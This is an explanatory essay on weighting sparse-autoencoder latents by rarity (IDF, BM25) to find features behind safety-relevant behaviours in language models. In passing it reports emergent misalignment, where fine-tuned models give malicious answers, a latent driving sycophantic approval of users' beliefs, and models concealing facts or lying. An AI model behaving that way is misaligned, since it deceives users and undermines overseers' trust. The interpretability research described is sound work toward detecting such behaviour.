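# Weighting by rarity to find safety-relevant features in language models

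## Sparse features and the problem of finding the few behind a behavior

Interpretability research tries to explain a language model's behavior from the numbers inside it. A standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few parts from a large learned dictionary. Many of the parts represent concepts people can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, security holes in code, and deception. A safety researcher usually wants the few parts that matter for one behavior, such as lying or refusing a request, but the dictionary may have millions of entries.

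Search engine designers have long faced a similar problem. The most common words in a document don't help much in finding it, because most other documents contain them too. Search engines therefore give more weight to words that few documents contain. The usual weight is the inverse document frequency (IDF), which grows with the logarithm of a word's rarity. Several research groups have applied IDF to SAEs.

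### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and later layers use these numbers, called the model's internal activations, to predict what comes next. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries.

A single entry seldom means anything by itself. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, work from the hypothesis that a model represents each property as a direction in the space of all the entries, and that it fits in more properties than there are entries by letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. It has two halves. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which describes a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma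 3 models, write the first half, the encoder, as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $x$ is the list of activations at one token, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are numbers that the SAE learns in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values (and in some designs small positive ones) to zero. The result $f(x)$ is much longer than $x$, and almost all of it is zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to get the original list back:

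$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by the matching entry of $f(x)$ and adds up the results. Training rewards the SAE for bringing $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalizes it for using many non-zero entries. The objective has no term for safety, or even for whether a person could understand the directions.

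A latent is one unit of the dictionary, with its entry in $f(x)$ and its direction. Many papers call it a "feature", but McDougall and colleagues use "feature" for the property that a latent supposedly represents. The distinction is useful because a latent may represent its feature badly. A latent's activation is its entry in $f(x)$, which is zero when the latent is absent from a token and larger the more strongly it is present.

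A latent's activation density is the share of tokens in a large body of text, the reference corpus, on which its activation is above zero. The average density is the average number of latents active at a token divided by the total number of latents, and SAE papers normally report both figures. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE for the open model Gemma-2-9B with 131,072 latents, of which about 114 are active at a token, so the average latent is active on 0.087% of tokens. Some latents are active far more often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens.

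### The size of the search

Dictionaries for open models typically have 131,072 latents. The companies that train the largest models have built much larger dictionaries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. The number of latents active at a token grows much more slowly than the dictionary. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it stayed below 300 on average.

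An OpenAI study suggests how few features may matter to a behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad material, such as wrong advice on car maintenance, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Their SAE for GPT-4o had 2.1 million latents. They kept the 1,000 or so whose average activation had risen most after fine-tuning, tested each for its effect on the model's answers, and ended with ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment, or one in 210,000.

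Millions of latents are too many for people to read by hand (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*), so language models write the descriptions. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, a model is given the passages that activate a latent most strongly and some that activate it less strongly, with the activating tokens highlighted, and writes a short explanation. A second model is then given the explanation and fourteen shuffled passages, ten of them random, and guesses which ones activate the latent. The explanation's score is the share of guesses that are right.

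Such a description summarizes the text that a latent was active on, and it can be wrong for other text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested latents whose descriptions concerned meaning rather than spelling or grammar by giving the model the same sentences in Serbian. The latents missed the meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English sentences. Searching descriptions for the word "deception" therefore finds latents whose strongest examples, probably in English, were described as deception by another model.

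To learn what a latent does, researchers have to look at its effect on the model's output, which they commonly do in three ways. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, or replaces it with an average over many prompts, and measures what changes. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much the latent's activity changed a given output, without changing the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use attribution because ablation needs a separate run of the model for every latent, which would take too much compute for two million latents.

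Steering can have large effects, though not always only the intended ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with one latent chosen because it was active on the words of a refusal. Refusals rose from 69% to 95% on the harmful requests in one test set, and from 3% to 52% on the harmless requests. Steering with a random latent cut refusals of the harmful requests to about 2%, so a change in behavior under steering is weak evidence until it has been compared with the effect of random latents.

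### Why the strongest latents are usually the wrong ones

Sorting latents by their average activation over the tokens of prompts that show the behavior would shorten the list, but it can rank latents that are always active above those that respond to a few relevant tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. A latent with an activation of 5 on every token averages 5, while one with an activation of 60 on the three relevant tokens and zero elsewhere averages 1.8. The first latent ranks higher, but it would also rank near the top for any other prompt, so its rank is uninformative about this one.

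Yang and colleagues saw an extreme case of this. They match items between systems that describe the same things in different ways, such as two databases or two languages for mathematical proofs, by comparing the items' average activations. They then measured how much each latent contributed to the similarity in 2,315 correctly matched pairs. Without weighting, a latent described as "mathematical or programming notation" was among the five largest contributors in 99% of the pairs. It is active on 99% of the tokens in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The description fits some of the pairs, which are formulas, but the latent was also the largest contributor to the similarity between the Chinese word for "fee" and the English phrase "fee for conference".

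*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) has a smaller example from an SAE for a retrieval model, which turns passages into lists of numbers for search. For a passage on the cost of living in the 1960s, generic latents ranked high by raw activation, such as one for definitions and distinctions between concepts. A latent for financial and social benchmarks around 1960 rose to the top only after IDF weighting.

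Sun and colleagues give good reasons to think that these generic latents aren't just noise from training. When they removed the directions of the dense latents from a model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, hardly any dense latents appeared, which suggests that dense latents represent something in the model itself. Some of them track the position in a sentence or paragraph, some favor next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and at least one pair varies with how uncertain the model's prediction is. A model needs this sort of information nearly everywhere, but a researcher looking for deception doesn't need it.

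Comparing two models removes part of the problem, since whatever they share cancels out, but not all of it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned each of four open models once on harmful advice and once on good advice from the same field, then ranked latents by the difference in average activation. Most of the top 200 still related to things like conversation structure or the presence of a particular token. The researchers read the descriptions and picked about 30 candidates per model for steering. A fifth of these induced misalignment, and a latent's rank did not correlate with how well it steered.

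### The analogy with document search

Yang and colleagues call the output of an SAE "a bag of named concepts", after the "bag of words" used in older search methods, which represent a document by its words and ignore their order. *Latent Terms* (2026) treats the latents of retrieval models as a vocabulary ready for BM25, a search formula built on IDF. In safety research, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, multiply a latent's average activation by a rarity term when they look for facts that a model conceals. They reason that latents that are active very often may be uninformative. All three rely on roughly the following correspondence.

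| Document search | Language model with an SAE |
|---|---|
| Term | Latent |
| Document | Prompt |
| Term frequency: how often the term occurs in the document | Activation of the latent on the prompt |
| Document frequency: how many documents contain the term | Number of prompts in the reference corpus that activate the latent |
| Query | Behavior, such as deception (**weak match**) |

The fourth row is measured over prompts and activation density over tokens, so the two can differ greatly. If every prompt has a thousand tokens and a latent is active on exactly one token in each, its density of 0.1% makes it look rare, but its document frequency is 100%.

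The last row is weak because a query already consists of terms. Someone who types "bassoon repair" has told the search engine which terms to look up, and IDF only sets how much each one counts. A behavior comes with no such list of latents, so the safety researcher has to find them, starting from the prompts. This is the reverse of a search engine, which starts from known terms and finds documents. Without a query, the product of activation and rarity picks out what is unusual about a prompt, which may or may not be the behavior.

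### Rare behaviors, rare latents and specific latents

Much of the appeal of rarity weighting comes from how easy it is to confuse three properties. A behavior is rare if the model seldom does it. A latent is rare if few tokens or prompts activate it. A latent is specific to a behavior if it is active on, or affects, that behavior and not others. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), for example, treats activation density as a measure of "how general or specific" an SAE's latents are.

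An office inbox shows how the three differ. Embezzlement is rare, but the emails that carry it out are full of "invoice" and "approve", which are common throughout the inbox. "Bassoon" rarely appears in office mail and has nothing to do with embezzlement. "Unsubscribe" is quite specific to newsletters and mailing lists, but it is also one of the most common words in the inbox.

Among latents, too, being rare, being specific to a behavior and driving that behavior don't always go together. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied one model with broad emergent misalignment and another that approved of users' beliefs when it should not have. The same latent ranked first by attribution in both, and it was also the strongest they found for steering toward either behavior. Its top examples on web text were long political arguments, which are ordinary material, so there is no particular reason to expect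 the latent to be rare. It also isn't specific to either behavior, since it drives both. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge latent of Templeton and colleagues responds at high activations to almost nothing except the bridge, which few texts mention, but it is no help at all with deception. A latent for refusals could be perfectly specific and still look common if the reference corpus were a log of harmful requests.

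A latent can be specific to a concept in two ways, which Templeton and colleagues test separately. The concept can be reliably present when the latent is active, and changing the latent can change the model's behavior as its description would suggest. A latent can pass the first test for lying because it is active on crime novels, yet play no part in any lie the model tells. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

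If a behavior is rare in the reference corpus, a latent that is active only on that behavior must be rare there too. But a latent's rarity is weak evidence that it is specific to such a behavior, because nearly all latents are rare. Yang and colleagues' dictionary has 131,072 latents, of which 114 are active at an average token. At most 11,400 of them can therefore be active on more than 1% of tokens, so at least 91% are active on 1% or less. Weighting by rarity can move the notation latent off the top of a list, but well over 100,000 other latents are rare by the same standard.

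Does weighting latents by rarity help find the few that produce a safety-relevant behavior, or does it only filter out generic ones? Does it add anything when researchers already have labelled examples of the behavior or can compute attribution?

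## Inverse document frequency and the assumptions behind it

Karen Spärck Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, proposed IDF after her attempt to group related words automatically had failed. The groups were meant to let a search for one word also find documents containing the others in its group. In *IDF term weighting and IR research lessons* (2004), she recalled that words found in many documents dominated the groups, so the extra matches brought in more irrelevant documents than relevant ones. She gave up on groups and looked at how many documents each word occurred in.

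### Specificity as use

Librarians had used the "specificity" of an index term to mean how detailed its meaning was, so "cocoa" was more specific than "beverage". Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, measured it instead by the number of documents to which a term applies, because nobody can foresee how a collection will grow. Even a word with a precise meaning stops being useful for search once a large share of the documents contain it. In one of her three test collections, on information science, the stem "index-" occurred in 199 of 797 documents. In another, on aerodynamics, "flow-" occurred in 144 of 200.

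Her definition makes every rare term specific, whatever it is about. The rare stems in her collections included "xerograph-", "silver-" and "logarithm-", which otherwise have little in common. Interpretability researchers use "specific" in her sense when they treat a low activation density as a sign that a latent is specific.

Spärck Jones found that simply deleting frequent words did more harm than good, because people's requests depend on them. In the aerodynamics collection, the average term in the vocabulary occurred in nine documents, while the average term in a request occurred in about 32. In the information science collection, a search could find at most 75% of the relevant documents before the most frequent terms were deleted, and at most 25% afterwards.

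So she kept all the terms and gave the frequent ones less weight, using a formula that her colleague Roger Needham suggested. The original weights were whole numbers, and a term's weight rose by about one each time its document frequency halved. In the collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 had a weight of 2, and a term found in three had a weight of 7. A document's score was the sum of the weights of the request terms it contained. This weighting beat unweighted matching in all three collections, and the improvement was as large as any other method had achieved, including carefully built thesauri.

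The usual modern form drops the rounding:

$$\text{idf}(t) = \log\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the term $t$. With natural logarithms and 100,000 documents, a term found in every document has an IDF of 0, one found in 1,000 has 4.6, and one found in ten has 9.2. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies all the weights by the same number, so it leaves the ranking alone.

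Spärck Jones's intuition would fit $N/n$ just as well without the logarithm. *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* (Robertson, 2004) gives a reason for the logarithm. The fraction $n/N$ estimates the probability that a random document contains the term. If terms occur independently, the probability that a document contains two of them is the product of their probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the IDF of the pair is the sum of the two IDFs, which is convenient because search engines add weights. Terms don't really occur independently, and Robertson offers the argument only as a reason to prefer the logarithm to a linear function.

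### From the relevance weight to IDF

A better justification for IDF starts from relevance, which doesn't appear in the IDF formula. *Relevance weighting of search terms* (Robertson and Spärck Jones, 1976) derives the best weight for a query term from the probability $p$ that a relevant document contains the term and the probability $q$ that a non-relevant document contains it.

Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out the steps. A search engine should rank documents by their probability of being relevant. Ranking them by the odds of relevance gives the same order, and by Bayes' rule the odds for a document $d$ are

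$$\frac{P(\text{rel}\mid d)}{P(\text{non-rel}\mid d)} = \frac{P(d\mid \text{rel})}{P(d\mid \text{non-rel})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{rel})}{P(\text{non-rel})}$$

The last fraction is the same for every document, so it can't affect the order. Now describe a document only by which query terms it contains, and suppose that the terms occur independently of one another among the relevant documents, and likewise among the non-relevant ones. The remaining ratio then splits into one factor per query term: $p/q$ if the document contains the term, and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Finally, subtract from every document the score of a document with no query terms at all. The order stays the same, absent terms now count for nothing, and a term that is present adds

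$$w = \log\frac{p}{q} - \log\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$$

This is the relevance weight. A word that occurs in 60% of relevant documents and 1% of the others has a weight of 5.0. A word that occurs in 60% of both has a weight of zero, because finding it in a document doesn't change the odds that the document is relevant.

If a user has already marked $R$ documents as relevant, and $r$ of them contain the term, then $r/R$ is an estimate of $p$. Before the first search there are no such judgments. Croft and Harper (1979), in *Using Probabilistic Models of Document Retrieval Without Relevance Information*, showed what to do in that case. Almost every document in a large collection is irrelevant to any given query, so the term's frequency in the whole collection, $n/N$, is a good estimate of $q$. Nothing is known about $p$, so they gave it the same value for every query term.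 The relevance weight becomes

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{N-n}{n}$$

With $p = 0.5$ the first part is zero, which leaves $\log\frac{N-n}{n}$. For a rare term, $N-n$ is almost $N$, so the result is approximately IDF. On a collection of 1,400 documents, Croft and Harper's method did better than the conventional search strategies of the time.

The two formulas diverge for common terms. A term found in more than half of the documents has a negative weight under Croft and Harper's formula, so containing that query word would lower a document's score. Robertson attributes this problem to the fixed $p$, since a word that occurs in most documents probably occurs in most of the relevant ones too. The original $\log(N/n)$ equals the relevance weight if $p = 1/(2 - n/N)$, which rises from 0.5 for a very rare term to 1 for a term found in every document.

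Search engines seldom produce negative weights, because they usually discard words like "the" and "of" beforehand. Latents could receive them often. In Yang and colleagues' dictionary, latents are active on an average of 0.087% of tokens. If a latent with that density were active on tokens scattered at random through prompts of 1,000 tokens each, it would be active somewhere in 58% of the prompts and would have a negative weight. Anyone applying rarity weights to long prompts should therefore use $\log(N/n)$ or count over shorter passages.

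The derivation rests on five premises:

1. A term is either present in a document or absent from it.
2. Terms occur independently of one another among the relevant documents, and also among the non-relevant ones.
3. Nearly all documents are non-relevant.
4. Every query term has the same probability $p$ of occurring in a relevant document.
5. A user has already chosen the query terms.

### IDF as information, and IDF as clustering

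A more popular explanation of IDF uses neither relevance nor a query. In information theory, $-\log P$ is often interpreted as the amount of information in an event with probability $P$, and IDF has exactly this form. On this interpretation, a rare latent deserves more weight because it is more informative.

Robertson once held this view and later argued against it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved his results for entropy, which is an average over all possible messages. For two messages with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, the entropy is about half a bit, which means that a long sequence of them can be compressed to about half its length. The values for the individual messages are 0.17 and 3.18 bits, and Robertson knows of no theorem that gives these numbers a comparable meaning.

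His other objection applies more directly to latents. If a word carries $-\log P$ of information, it does so whether or not it is in the query, so there is no reason to leave any word in the document out of the score. The amount depends only on the corpus, not on what the searcher is looking for. Likewise, a latent's rarity is the same for a researcher looking for deception as for one looking for recipes.

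Church and Gale (1995), in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, had a different idea of why document frequency is useful. They compared it with the total number of times a word occurs. In 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989, "boycott" and "somewhat" both occurred about 1,000 times, but only "boycott" is any good as a keyword. If a word's $f$ occurrences fell at random over $D$ stories, following a Poisson distribution, the number of stories containing it would be about

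$$D\,(1 - e^{-f/D})$$

By chance, "somewhat" and "boycott" would each be expected to occur in roughly 1,005 stories. "Somewhat" occurred in 979, close to that number, but "boycott" occurred in only 676, because a story that mentions a boycott once is likely to be about it and mention it again. "Lying" fell in between, at 853 stories, perhaps because it can mean lying down as well as telling lies.

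"Boycott" and "somewhat" have similar IDFs, 7.0 and 6.4 (with logarithms to base 2), but they differ in the gap between their observed document frequency and the one expected by chance. That gap tends to be largest for words of middling frequency, and Church and Gale conjectured that the best keywords are also among these words. They pointed out that this conflicts with the usual practice of favoring extremely rare words however they are distributed.

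Researchers can easily make the same comparison for latents by counting active tokens as well as active prompts. A latent active on 1,000 tokens in a corpus of 100,000 prompts should turn up in about 995 prompts by chance. If it turns up in only 200, it probably tracks something that some prompts are about. The test is nearly useless for a latent active on only three tokens, because chance predicts three prompts and the count can't go below one. The test also favors topics over behaviors. A latent for bassoons would pass easily, but a latent for a single evasive word in each of many unrelated conversations would look scattered by chance, like the word "somewhat".

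### What the premises become for latents

Spärck Jones's word lists recorded only whether a term applied to a document, so presence was already binary in her data. A latent's activation is a number, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the latent counts as present. Zero is the obvious choice, but a different threshold can change the IDF considerably. Suppose a latent's activation is above zero on 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, and above 5 on only 20 of them. Its IDF is 4.6 with a threshold of zero and 8.5 with a threshold of 5. The lower threshold isn't always the right one, because weak activations can match a latent's description less well than strong ones. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, is reliable at high activations. TF-IDF brings activation strength back by multiplying it by the IDF, but the derivation above gives no reason for that multiplication. BM25 has a better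 justification for including strength, and it limits how much strength can raise the score.

Search engines work well even though words don't occur independently. Robertson explains this partly by noting that the premise only requires independence within the relevant documents and within the rest. Two good query terms can still occur together often in the whole collection, because both are linked to relevance. The premise matters when a method adds up weights over many latents, as Yang and colleagues do to match items, because near-duplicate latents then count more than once. It matters less when latents are ranked one at a time.

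Near-duplicates cause a different problem for such a list. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for flattery, active on 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, and a larger SAE divides the same prompts among ten latents, each active on 100. The IDF rises from 4.6 to 6.9 although the model hasn't changed. Document frequency therefore depends partly on dictionary size, a setting with no equivalent for English words, and IDFs from different SAEs aren't directly comparable.

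In a library, it is usually safe to assume that nearly all documents are non-relevant. In safety research, whether this holds depends on which prompts the researcher put into the reference corpus. Suppose a latent is active on every refusal and on nothing else. In a corpus of 100,000 ordinary conversations with 100 refusals, its IDF is 6.9. In a corpus of harmful requests of the same size with 40,000 refusals, its IDF is only 0.9, because $n/N$ is then a poor estimate of $q$, which is zero. A researcher can avoid this by counting over text in which the behavior is rare, an option that a search engine doesn't have. The text should also resemble the prompts under study, because IDFs can change even within one source. Church and Gale found that for 53 equally frequent words in one news agency's output, the IDFs from 1989 had a correlation of 0.80 with those from 1988, but only 0.48 with those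 from 1992.

The premise of a constant $p$ is doubtful even for words. In *Term Frequency and Term Value*, Robertson (1981) estimated relevance weights for 650 query terms in a collection whose relevant documents were known. If $p$ were constant, rarer terms would have had higher weights. He found little or no relationship between a term's frequency and its weight, which implies that the common query terms were also more common in relevant documents. Yet reducing the weight of frequent terms had improved search in that collection, as it had in other collections. Robertson called this a puzzle and suggested that interactions between terms, which the theory leaves out, might explain it. By 2004 he was more confident that the theory accounts for IDF's success, but the 1981 result is a reason not to treat a high IDF as a measurement of relevance.

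A constant $p$ of 0.5 would mean that each latent is active on half of the prompts that show the behavior, which can be impossible for very rare latents. A latent active on three prompts in the corpus can satisfy this only if at most six prompts show the behavior. If 200 do, $p$ is at most 0.015. In general $p$ can't exceed $n/R$, so once a latent is active on fewer prompts than show the behavior, the rarer it is, the less of the behavior it can account for. Accordingly, in a model by Gerard Salton, Clement Yu and K. Lam, which Robertson discusses in the 1981 paper, the value of an average query term peaks where $n$ equals $R$ and falls on both sides. Robertson couldn't test the peak, because hardly any query terms in his collection occurred in fewer documents than were relevant. A dictionary with millions of latents may have a great many that are active on fewer prompts than show the behavior.

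### Weighting chosen terms and choosing terms

The formula assumes that a user chose the query terms, which is easy to miss because no symbol represents it. The derivation introduced this assumption when it described documents by the query terms alone. Robertson and Zaragoza justify this by saying that people tend to choose words connected with what they want, whereas it is sensible to start by assuming that a random word from the vocabulary has no connection with relevance. Under that assumption, the random word's $p$ equals its $q$, so its relevance weight is zero however rare it is. For the query "bassoon repair", a search engine therefore ignores thousands of words rarer than "bassoon".

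A feature search has no query, so by the same reasoning every latent starts with a weight of zero. Ranking latents by IDF therefore uses IDF to choose among them.

For example, a researcher might have a reference corpus of 100,000 prompts, including one transcript in which a model may have lied. Three latents are active on the transcript, each at its mean activation over the prompts where it is active. The scores use natural logarithms.

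| Latent | Prompts that activate it | Mean activation | IDF | Activation × IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 10 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| B | 1,000 | 3 | 4.61 | 13.8 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 10.41 | 15.6 |

A ranks first by activation alone. IDF moves it to last, which is probably right, since a latent active on half of all prompts is unlikely to be specific to lying. But IDF also ranks C above B, and it doesn't measure whether either latent is related to lying. C might equally represent a rare kind of deceit or a brand of printer mentioned in three prompts.

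More data wouldn't settle it. If another sample of 100,000 prompts activated C eight times, its score would be 14.2, still higher than B's. Excluding latents below some minimum count doesn't help much either. A minimum of 100 prompts would exclude C, but any latent active on exactly 100 prompts would need an activation of only 2 to match B's score.

C is the best of the three for finding a document when the query is the document itself. Kishore Papineni, whose work Robertson reviews, found in 2001 that IDF gives the best weights for this task, assuming independence. C narrows 100,000 prompts to three, while B narrows them only to 1,000. IDF without a query is therefore a good way to identify a particular transcript, but the researcher already has the transcript and doesn't need to find it.

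Search engine designers have had to choose terms as well. After a first search, an engine can add words to the query from documents that the user marked as relevant, and it needs some way to pick them. Robertson (1990), in *On Term Selection for Query Expansion*, argued that picking terms and weighting them require different formulas. As Robertson and Zaragoza explain, the relevance weight favors very rare terms, which may be good evidence when they occur but occur in too few documents to make much difference. They describe a different score for picking, the offer weight:

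$$\text{offer weight} = (p - q)\,w$$

The offer weight measures how much adding a term to the query would widen the gap between the average scores of relevant and non-relevant documents. In *Simple, proven approaches to text retrieval*, Robertson and Spärck Jones (1994) recommend ranking candidate terms by an estimate of the offer weight, adding the top 10 or 20, and then returning to the relevance weight for the search. They expect the list to include "some rubbish terms", which the good ones will outweigh. They warn that the approach depends on a reasonable first request, preferably with at least five content words.

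The offer weight can't help a search that has no information about relevance. With $p$ fixed at 0.5 and $w = \log\frac{N-n}{n}$, it is 0 for A, 2.3 for B and 5.2 for C, so C still ranks first. The formula needs a value of $p$ for each latent, estimated from examples of the behavior.

Averaging over many examples supplies a rough one. Suppose the researcher has 100 transcripts containing lies. A is active on 50 of them, B on 75 and C on one, each at its usual strength. Their average activations over all 100 are 5, 2.25 and 0.015. Multiplying these by IDF gives 3.5 for A, 10.4 for B and 0.2 for C. The average takes the place of $p$ in the offer weight, and IDF only has to lower A's rank, which is close to what Spärck Jones designed it for. The result still depends on what else the transcripts have in common. If all 100 lies are told to customers asking for refunds, a latent for refunds may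 be active on every transcript and as rare in the corpus as B, and IDF cannot distinguish the two.

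## BM25 and what its two corrections mean for feature activations

TF-IDF multiplies a term's count by its IDF, which lets one word dominate a document's score. A page that repeats "bassoon" 20 times scores 20 times as high for that word as a page that uses it once, although it is hardly 20 times as likely to be about bassoons. Long documents also have an advantage simply because they contain more words. BM25, which researchers at City University in London developed in the early 1990s, corrects both problems. Saturation limits how much repetition can add to the score, and length normalization discounts counts in long documents.

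A document's BM25 score is a sum over the query terms:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{query}} \text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\dfrac{L}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the term occurs in the document, $L$ is the document's length, and $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average document length in the collection. The theory does not specify values for the constants $k_1$ and $b$. Lucene, an open-source search library, sets them to 1.2 and 0.75 by default.

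In a document of average length the bracket equals 1, so only $k_1$ affects how much repeated occurrences count. With $k_1 = 1.2$, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.38 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier never reaches 2.2. If $k_1$ is zero, only the word's presence counts, while a very large $k_1$ makes the formula behave like TF-IDF. $b$ runs from 0, which switches length normalization off, to 1, which applies it in full. With $b = 0.75$, a document of twice the average length has a bracket of 1.75, and a single occurrence in it multiplies the IDF by 0.71 instead of 1.

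### Eliteness and the ceiling on a term's weight

Saturation comes from a theory of why some documents use a word more than others. Robertson and Walker (1994), in *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, call a document "elite" for a word if it is about the concept the word represents. Nobody can observe eliteness directly, but the word's count is evidence of it. In the two-Poisson model, which Robertson and Walker took from Stephen Harter, counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$ in elite documents and a smaller mean $\mu$ in all others. In this model, relevance depends only on eliteness, so a count matters only as evidence of it.

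The weight has the same form as the relevance weight, with counts in place of presence:

$$w(f) = \log\frac{P(f\mid\text{rel})\;P(0\mid\text{non-rel})}{P(f\mid\text{non-rel})\;P(0\mid\text{rel})}$$

Each probability is a mixture of the two Poisson distributions. Suppose that 60% of relevant documents and 1% of the others are elite for a word, and that the word occurs four times on average in elite documents and 0.5 times elsewhere. The weight is then 0.3 for one occurrence, 3.0 for three and 4.9 for five. A document with five occurrences is almost certainly elite, so a sixth adds very little to the weight. The weight never exceeds 5.0, which is roughly the relevance weight that eliteness would have if a search engine could observe it.

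Counts of real words fit the idea of a hidden topic fairly well. Church and Gale describe a related model by Slava Katz, in which some documents have no chance of containing a word and the rest have chances that vary. Katz's formulas, applied to Church and Gale's counts, imply that only 2% of news stories had any chance of containing "boycott", while about a third could have contained "somewhat".

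The full two-Poisson formula has four unknowns for every term, and earlier attempts to estimate them had improved search very little. Robertson and Walker therefore replaced it with a simple curve, $f/(k_1+f)$, which also rises from zero to a ceiling. They multiplied this by the relevance weight, which becomes a form of IDF when nobody has judged any documents for relevance. They chose $k_1$ by trial and error, and values of about 1 to 2 worked best on their test collection.

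Using IDF in place of the true ceiling is harmless when a user has picked sensible query words, but risky for latents. If a latent for lying is also active on crime novels, a strong activation makes it nearly certain that the text concerns lying but doesn't show whether the model is lying, so the ceiling should be low. BM25 would instead set the ceiling by the latent's rarity, which could make it too high, and saturation would not correct this because it only keeps the latent's contribution below the ceiling.

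This theory gives TF-IDF less support. Robertson and Walker show that the weight grows in proportion to the count only if eliteness and relevance are the same. For a latent, that would mean it already separates the prompts that show the behavior from those that don't. Even then, the slope would be $\log(\lambda/\mu)$, which does not depend on rarity.

The simple curve, $f/(k_1+f)$, also loses the S shape that the full formula can have. It rises fastest at the start, whereas in the example above the second and third occurrences add more than the first, because a single occurrence may be accidental. Robertson and Walker suggested $f^c/(k_1^c+f^c)$, with $c$ above 1, to restore the S shape, but did not test it. This curve seems a better fit for latents than standard BM25 because it discounts weak activations, which are often less reliable.

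Some evidence suggests that presence carries most of the information in latents too. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed each latent's activations over a text, then replaced every sum above 1 with 1 and every other sum with 0. They trained classifiers on these values for tasks such as detecting toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). These classifiers beat ones trained on the TF-IDF of words and did about as well as the best method that kept the magnitudes. The result supports discarding magnitude but isn't evidence for weighting by rarity, because the classifiers learned which latents mattered from labelled examples.

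### Negative weights

Standard BM25 uses Croft and Harper's version of IDF, with small additions that keep the logarithm finite:

$$\log\frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}$$

BM25's rarity weight turns negative for terms found in more than half of the documents. A latent active on 80,000 of 100,000 prompts would have a weight of −1.39. The saturation factor multiplies that weight, so a stronger activation would lower the prompt's score more.

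Lucene avoids this by adding 1 inside the logarithm. The expression then simplifies to $\log\frac{N+1}{n+0.5}$, which is almost exactly the original $\log(N/n)$, and the latent's weight becomes 0.22. Another search engine, ATIRE, uses $\log(N/n)$ itself. *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) compared eight versions of BM25 on three collections of news articles and found no significant differences in search quality. But it removed very common words beforehand, so it provides little evidence about terms found in most documents. An SAE may have many latents that are this common, and for those the choice of formula determines whether a strong activation raises or lowers the score.

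### Activations have no natural unit

In BM25, $k_1$ is a number of occurrences, the count at which a term in an average-length document reaches half of its maximum score. Activations have no natural unit like the single occurrence. Multiplying all of an SAE's activations by ten and dividing its directions by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged. SAE designers usually prevent this rescaling by fixing the length of every direction at 1, but the activations then depend on the size of the numbers inside the model, which varies between models and layers.

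BM25 scores depend heavily on the scale of the activations. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and no length correction, activations of 0.5 and 5 score 0.65 and 1.77. If both activations are multiplied by ten, they score 1.77 and 2.15, so the gap shrinks by about two thirds even though the model hasn't changed. Multiplying $k_1$ by ten as well would restore the original proportions. The length correction isn't affected by scale because it divides a length by an average length, so the units cancel.

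Even within one layer, equal activations can mean different things. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that an activation depends both on how well a token's list of numbers lines up with the latent's direction and on how large those numbers are overall. Most current models rescale the list before each processing step, which removes nearly all information about overall size. When Naihin and Stambler swapped directions between random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped sizes. A latent may therefore be twice as active on one token as on another without the first token lining up any better with its direction.

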